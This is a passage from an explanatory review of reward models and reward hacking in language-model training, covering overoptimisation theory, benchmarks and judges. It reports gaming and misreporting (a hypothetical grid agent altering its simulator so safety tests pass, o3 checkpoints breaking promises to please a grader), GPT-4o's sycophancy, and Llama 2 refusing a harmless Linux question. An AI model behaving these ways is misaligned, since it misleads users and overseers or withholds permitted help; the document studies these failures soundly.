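The proof treats the two limits separately. A starting policy chosen without information about the rewards gets average quality. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy within $K$ of it can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive number $t$. Minimizing this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The model assumes that answers' qualities are independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer. At best, the policy picks the best of those $2pM$ answers, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the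 average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

They also show that, with a large budget of comparisons, a policy can come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. With $M$ comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which ranks them completely, and then pick the best relevant one.

To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Qwen model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, from two prompts, to 300,000. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, used each proxy to select among the answers, and recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of selection.

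For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the choice between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ is much less certain. With exact labels, the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies. When the team added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the variation explained fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

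Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, a factor of 1.4. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it by a further 22%. The fitted lines include a constant, so measured gains need not grow by exactly these factors. The safe amount of optimisation also grows slowly. Ten times as many comparisons adds at most 2.3 to the useful KL limit, which in best-of-N sampling means drawing about ten times as many answers.

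These diminishing returns come partly from the task of selecting the best answer. Even a perfect judge would find the best of 1,000 answers only modestly better than the best of 100. The formula therefore shows that finding exceptional answers by selection gets steadily harder, not that extra comparisons are uninformative.

The percentages also overstate how closely the theory fits the experiment. Nobody had compared any of the answers to the 128 test prompts, so the proxies should have gained nothing on them under the assumption that answers are independent. All of the measured gain came from generalisation, which the proof leaves out. The gold standard was itself a reward model, and it may share biases with the proxies that human judgement lacks. The team trained no policies and only selected or reweighted answers from an existing model. They also used the gold scores to choose the best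 strength of selection, which a developer can't do. The result is good evidence about how the gains change with more data, but weaker evidence about how strongly a developer can optimise against a real reward model before the answers get worse.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a guarantee that holds however a policy is trained. They call a proxy "unhackable" if changing the policy in a way that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. In their example, someone wants a robot to clean three rooms and values each equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the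 other two rooms.

The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a language model can give each answer with any probability, which makes the standard almost impossible to meet. Suppose three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 1 and an average true value of 1. Switching to a policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% raises the average score to 1.2 but lowers the average true value to 0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such mixtures are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a single prompt, this means that every gap between scores has to be proportional to the true gap, and comparisons don't guarantee that even with unlimited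 data.

They conclude that learned rewards are perhaps better treated as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it counts a proxy as hackable if any harmful improvement exists, whether or not training would find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a standard that is easier to meet. A proxy must correlate with true reward on the starting policy's answers, and hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting one. The flawed reward model in the table has a correlation of 0.65 with quality, so it is a reasonable proxy by this definition, and drawing 1,000 answers counts as hacking.

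The paper also shows how far such a proxy can be trusted. Let $r$ be the correlation, and measure all gains in standard deviations. One can split the score into a part that tracks quality and a remainder that doesn't. The average of the remainder can't rise by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, another measure of how far a policy has moved. This gives

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

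For the reward model with only random error, $r$ is 0.71. Best-of-4 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.32, and it actually gains 0.73. No gain is guaranteed beyond N = 12, although quality keeps rising.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare answers common more heavily than the usual KL divergence does. A policy that always wrote the one-in-a-thousand flawed answer would have a KL divergence of 6.9 from the starting policy, only slightly more than best-of-1,000, but a chi-squared divergence of 999. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. But nobody knows how strongly a reward model correlates with what people value. A developer can estimate how strongly it correlates with further choices by similar raters, but they may make the same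 mistakes as the original raters.

### Could a capable optimiser cause a catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers much more powerful optimisation. Its example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent that acts at random does little damage. A very capable one might reduce outages for a while by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

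Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It assumes that the objective is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, and that the true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. Optimising an arbitrary reward must also lead to results far worse than doing nothing useful. Under these conditions, keeping the average result above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

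$$\text{bits} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, v\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome, and $v$ is the average value of optimising an arbitrary reward, plus an allowance for its spread. The divergence is between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. The bound grows as $p_{\text{att}}$ shrinks because the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

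If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so reaching the bound with comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them, several times the number Meta reported for *Llama 2*. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the minimum rises to about 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger, because describing a single outcome of a long-running agent might take terabytes.

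There is also a proof that limited capability can avert the harm. For any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than an uninformed policy, provided that such policies differ in how well they turn out. This result supports early stopping and penalties for drifting. It doesn't show that every proxy has a useful level of optimisation, or where a developer should stop.

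The paper states that its results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. Its conditions fit current language models only in part:

- **Independent values.** This is the least realistic condition. A reward model learns from one travel plan how to score another, and a second theorem allows for this only within fixed groups of outcomes, with no learning across groups.
- **Limited information.** The bound counts everything the proxy contains about true values, including what comes from pretraining, so the small size of comparison datasets doesn't show that a reward model falls short.
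- **Outcomes only.** Reward models for chatbots mostly score the words of an answer, without following what happens next. Rewards for agents that complete long tasks fit this condition better.
- **Full optimisation.** Developers stop training early and then usually freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues grant that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising such an objective, though they note the worry that it may behave as if it were.

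The theorem applies poorly to a chatbot that drafts emails. It is more relevant to agents that work for months towards a measured result, because they can take a much wider range of actions and people can compare only a tiny fraction of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Overoptimisation also takes more ordinary forms. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

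OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

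Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy for release decisions, and it launched the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

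The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on what people liked at the time, as the new reward did. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, had warned that labels can also depart from what people intend. A reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still have scored flattery higher whenever users preferred it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, the episode is strong evidence that a large company's combined rewards and tests can miss a behaviour the company explicitly discourages.

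### Models that pursue the grader's approval

GPT-4o could have learned to flatter simply because training rewarded flattery, without any understanding of how OpenAI scored its answers. A more capable model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even when it knows that the user or developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during capabilities-focused training that included no safety training.

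A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They chose this over the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

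Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints also more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap changed much less when neither of the conflicting preferences was the grader's.

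To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that other teams had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second model, on which the training to cheat had a weaker effect, shifted much less, as one would expect.

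These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about what earns reward. They don't give a rate for ChatGPT, because the checkpoints had no safety training and the tests mostly concern code. The invented documents also described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on human preferences. Højmark and colleagues point out that this dependence would be hard to train away, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full reward, so training has nothing to correct. The existing scaling laws don't cover this behavior, and Gao and colleagues expected that those laws might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

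### Countermeasures and how well they work

**KL limits** are the standard protection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence affected gold scores in the same way as stopping training early. The policy didn't go as far past the peak in gold score, but its answers were no better at any given distance from the starting policy. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

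A penalty also has to be strong enough. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. Despite a KL penalty, accuracy fell from 50% to 7% as the reward rose, mainly because answers grew until they hit the length limit, usually before giving the required "yes" or "no". The reward was hand-made and ignored correctness, so this example shows that a penalty can be too weak, but not how learned reward models fail.

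**Ensembles** average several reward models so that some of their errors cancel. In the example with only random error, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the quality of the highest-scoring of 16 answers from 1.25 to 1.58. If the models shared half of their error variance, perhaps because they have the same base model, it would rise only to 1.39. *Helping or Herding?* concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

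Pessimistic scoring takes the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. If only one of four models penalises a flaw, the lowest score still reflects it. In tests with a gold reward model, pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation and improved true quality, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting scores can fail where one trained on pessimistic scores succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers. Pessimistic scoring can't detect a flaw that every model misses, and it also penalises good answers that are unusual.

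**Fresh comparisons** address the cause of the decline more directly, because raters judge the answers that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain at distance $d$. With four rounds, quality would peak at four times the distance, and the gain at the peak would be four times as large. This prediction relies on simplifying assumptions and is not a measured effect, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a proof that its own method of correcting a proxy with feedback cannot produce a policy worse than the starting one.

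New comparisons don't correct errors that raters share, such as favoring flattery. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and its evaluator can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. The reward model's score also can't show a developer when to stop training, because it keeps rising after the actual quality of the outputs has peaked. Finding that peak requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

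## How reward models are tested and what a good result shows

Before developers train a policy on a reward model, they usually test the model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data. The model scores both answers in each pair, and the pair counts as correct if the answer people chose scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_{\text{chosen}} > r_{\text{rejected}}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

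Accuracy on test pairs only partly measures the weakest sense of "represents", predicting which answer people would pick, because it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. Suppose one model scores every chosen answer 0.01 points above the rejected one, and another scores it 5 points above. Both have perfect accuracy, but by the Bradley-Terry formula, the first predicts an almost even split on every pair and the second predicts 99% agreement. The test pairs also contain only answers already collected, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well the model will score the answers a policy writes once it trains on those scores.

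### Objective mismatch

Developers train a reward model to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, then train a policy to maximise the reward model's raw score. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this difference between the model's training and its use "objective mismatch". The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then plans with those predictions. In that setting, the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best plans.

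In RLHF, developers use different measures to train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the finished system. Progress on one measure doesn't always carry over to the others, though developers tend to assume it does. A policy's average score can climb steadily while the policy develops behavior that users don't want. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. When Lambert and Calandra wrote, reward models typically reached at most 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs. Newer reward models do better on most benchmarks, and researchers have since tested whether the better ones also produce better policies.

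### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It measured how often a model scored the better of two responses higher. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. This makes a given score much harder to reach than on pairs. If a model had a 90% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time.

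The last column of the table gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the published results, which averages 84.1%.

| Domain | What the right answer does | How the team labelled answers | Top model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Checking programs | 66.3% |
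| Mathematics | Gets the result right | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | Helps or refuses as appropriate | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | Stays on topic | Wrong answers came from subtly altered prompts | 98.4% |
| Ties | Gives any one of several correct answers | Manual check | 81.2% |

None of these labels comes from asking people which answer they prefer, so the benchmark measures agreement with a standard of correctness, not how well a model predicts people's choices. A reward model that copied human raters perfectly would lose points for sharing their tendency to miss factual errors in confident prose. The standard may still be closer to what people want on reflection than their hurried choices are.

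Ties is the only domain where the size of the gaps between scores matters. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a model might score "red" at 3, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the model still loses marks because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown.

Scores vary widely between models. Starling-RM-34B was among the top five on the original RewardBench, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 45.5% on the new one. Malik and colleagues found the Skywork model slightly ahead of the best language model acting as a judge, at 84.1% against 82.1%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of test results, covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated. Average scores also hide large differences between categories. In *Support Vector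 Rubrics* (2026), a judge that scores answers against written criteria reached 81.9% on precise instructions, where the Skywork model got 64.1%, but only 72.4% on safety, where the Skywork model got 96.7%.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model works in use. They had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and reasoning. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

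This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, within limits. The 113 models ranged from weak to strong, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among a few good models. Sixteen answers are also too few to reveal rare flawed ones that a reward model badly overrates.

The link was much weaker in policy training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and direct preference optimisation on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. PPO raised it to about the same level with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so a higher score in that range made little difference.

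Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, for instance when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The Instruct model and the Tulu model both descend from the same pretrained Llama, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Several of the benchmark's top scorers barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top model's recipe within their own lineage instead of downloading the model itself.

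### Accurate models that teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best of the N answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that these gaps can matter more than accuracy early in training. They study the variance of the scores across the answers a policy writes to a prompt. If those answers all score nearly the same, training gets almost no signal from the reward model.

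Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| Answer | True value | Score from model A | Score from model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Middling | 1 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Gibberish | −5 | −2 | −2 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly, while model B gets one wrong by scoring the poor answer above the middling one. In a simplified training step, the logarithm of each answer's relative probability changes by the answer's probability times how far its score is above or below the policy's average score. With model A, the best answer's probability rises from 33.3% to 33.4%, and the average true value rises by 0.002. With model B, that probability rises to 45%, and the average true value rises by 0.13. Model A improves the policy less because nearly the whole range of its scores separates real answers from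 gibberish, a distinction the policy didn't need to learn.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large. It applies to improvements in true quality as well as in the score.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B (the policy), and treated another reward model's scores as true quality. One reward kept the true ranking of answers but shrank the gaps between their scores. It improved the policy more slowly than ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the true scores improved the policy more slowly than a proxy did. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under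 the proxies and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the team deliberately built one of the six reward models to be accurate but make the policy learn slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, which makes sense because learning quickly doesn't help if the reward model rewards the wrong answers.

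The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's usual answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for every policy. This could partly explain why lineage mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort errors by their effect on training and find that some are harmless and a few speed training up.

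Suppose a policy chooses among three answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the values that Shang and colleagues use in a simulation. If it writes the best answer 1% of the time, the decent one 20% and the bad one 79%, its average reward is −0.62. The same simplified rule multiplies each answer's probability by its advantage over that average, so the decent answer gains 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, and the best one gains 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. The decent answer therefore takes over, which brings the average close to 0.8. The best answer then has a small advantage and a tiny probability, so it hardly grows. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

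Changing one score at a time shows the three kinds of error:

- **Helpful.** The reward model scores the decent answer at −1. Now only the best answer scores above average, and training moves straight towards it.
- **Harmless.** The bad answer scores −0.8 instead of −1. It is still below the policy's average and keeps losing probability.
- **Harmful.** The bad answer scores 0.9. The best answer still has the highest score, but the bad one is so common that the policy settles on it for a long time.

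Reward model errors on answers that the policy almost never produces are also harmless, but only for a given length of training. In the proof, the maximum probability these answers can have shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Errors that are harmless in a short training run may therefore matter in a longer one, which is consistent with overoptimisation.

Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains from training better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

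### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better answer, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the verdict. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model compares a sympathetic reply and a clinical one to a user whose presentation went terribly. It correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply's bulleted list is easier to scan. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation.

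They compared two judges that have almost the same accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The team then used each judge to train a policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across all the judges they studied, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the trained policy's performance was only 0.22 to 0.38. The correlation with performance was 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of cases in which the judge gave both a correct verdict and a matching reason.

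Those last figures are probably too good. They come from a handful of judges, four of which the team trained itself. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviews only for HelpSteer3, and graded how well the judges' reasons matched them. It also had the fewest wrong reasons of any judge, as one would expect since it was graded against its own explanations. A judge's written reason also may not be what decided its verdict. But the contrast between the two judges doesn't depend on the exact percentages. They were equally accurate on three benchmarks, yet training with them produced opposite results.

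Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its reasons that were wrong also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. A reward model that outputs only a number may have the same fault, but it gives no explanation to check.

### Particular users and particular experts

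General benchmarks test whether reward models prefer answers that nearly everyone would call better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can tell what suits one person. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user who asked it wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Gemini-3-Flash itself had the highest accuracy of any model in any of the three subjects, at 75.94%.

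The main test withholds everything about the user, so that figure doesn't measure how well the model fits individuals. Any accuracy above 50% must come from preferences the user shares with people in general, or from differences in overall quality. Human annotators did rate the rejected answers a little lower on helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers. When the team added the user's raw history to the prompt, accuracy fell. When they first converted the history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered, often to above its original level.

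Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts later results better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. Across six reward models, the rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With so few models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

Matching expert judgement is harder still. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the researchers' own papers. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao and colleagues turned these into pairs and used them to test three leading reward models from RewardBench. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed with the scientists on 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability and 49% for novelty. The same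 model averages 78.4% on RewardBench 2.

The method can succeed despite this failure. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scientists' own comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss, and in biology it reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They note that these figures exceed the 61% agreement between independent conference reviewers. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers in other fields. Even in a closer comparison, a model can predict raters better than they agree with each other.

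Models trained only on novelty ratings did slightly worse than chance on feasibility, at 41% to 49%. A general score for "a good hypothesis" therefore has to trade novelty against feasibility, and high accuracy on either one doesn't show how the score weighs them.

### Where to trust a score, and how to catch a failure

The evidence supports using a reward model to rank ordinary answers to the same prompt, on the kinds of task it has been tested on. Picking the best of 16 answers is the clearest case. Accuracy tests don't show that a score of 3 is good enough, or that it can be compared with a score on another prompt. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change accuracy, and comparisons don't determine that amount.

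A good benchmark result is also weak evidence that a reward model scores unfamiliar answers correctly. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on answers from other language models ranked 76% of pairs of those answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was about to train. Another, trained only on that policy's answers, ranked 63% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66% of the policy's. A public benchmark would have ranked the first model higher, although it was less accurate on the answers it was needed for. The most useful check is therefore to collect new human judgements on the policy's own answers, and to repeat this as the policy changes. With accuracy near 75%, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about six percentage points, and 1,000 pairs give about three.

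Splitting a reward model's results by style can expose a shortcut that its average score hides. RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small errors and to style, has easy pairs, where the correct answer also looks more polished, and hard pairs, where the wrong answer does. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 42.4% on the hard ones. Its overall average of 66.9% looks mediocre but doesn't reveal how often the model scored polished wrong answers above plainer correct ones. The problem is fixable, since the best Skywork model in the same comparison scored 97.6% on the easy pairs and 93.5% on the hard ones.

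A developer can also check how uncertain a score is. The diffusion model from Wang and colleagues samples many possible scores for each answer, and their distribution tends to have more separate peaks where human raters disagree. Developers can set aside the uncertain cases or rank answers by the low end of the range. But the spread of scores won't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

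Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above all answers without the flaw, a random sample of 200 answers has an 18% chance of including one. Reading the top-scoring answer from each of five batches of 1,000 would give a 99% chance of finding the flaw, provided the reader can recognise it.

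## Whether written principles and reasoning judges escape the limits of comparisons

Developers don't have to infer what people want from choices alone. They can write down what makes an answer good and have a language model, called a judge, apply that text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI did this in 2022 with one fixed list of principles for every kind of request. Newer methods often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a single prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning those decisions into a reward:

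$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a rubric for the Lisbon trip gives 3 points for covering the weekend, 2 for a timed schedule and 5 for addressing wheelchair access at every stop. Answer A, which says access at two places is uncertain, scores 0.8. Answer B, which says every stop is step-free, scores 1 even if that is false. Changing the last criterion to require no false claims about access would leave A at 0.8 but lower B to 0.5 if its claim is false.

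### From a principle to a score

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a judge that takes a prompt, several answers and a principle in ordinary language, such as favouring clear wording without jargon or putting correctness before length. The judge writes out its reasoning, scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them all in one pass.

The team wrote 200 principles and used 150 of them for training. Four language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, scored and ranked answers by how well they followed each principle. An algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which enough of the four models (three, for example) supported the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons. The team used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce these rankings. The penalty for swapping two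 answers was larger when they differed more in quality. The method still learns from comparisons, but language models made them, and each comparison came with the principle used to judge it.

The judge ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on principles it had not seen in training, compared with 63.0% to 71.4% for three conventional reward models. Its accuracy fell to 73.9% when it scored answers without reasoning first. A version that was never shown any principles reached 67.4%, though part of that drop comes from the test's design, because the correct order depends on the principle.

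The judge also chose correctly on 84.4% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer looks more polished. The best conventional reward model in the study scored 56.1%. A newer Skywork reward model has since scored higher than the judge without using a written principle. But a developer can change the judge's standard by editing a sentence, which isn't possible with a conventional reward model.

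As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues trained a policy with one new principle and 2,000 prompts, without collecting new preference data. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and not refuse safe requests. The policy kept a high refusal rate on unsafe requests and refused slightly fewer safe ones. GPT-4.1 preferred its writing to that of a policy trained with a Skywork reward model, but GPT-4.1 had also supplied some of the judge's training labels.

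### What laboratories report using

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using automatic checks for mathematics and code, and a reward model trained on preference data for tasks such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to check, it now uses rubrics and has the model being trained judge answers as well as write them. Reinforcement learning improves both skills, and the company says it needs only a minimal set of human annotations. DeepSeek applies these rewards to more than ten specialist models, then trains the final model to imitate them.

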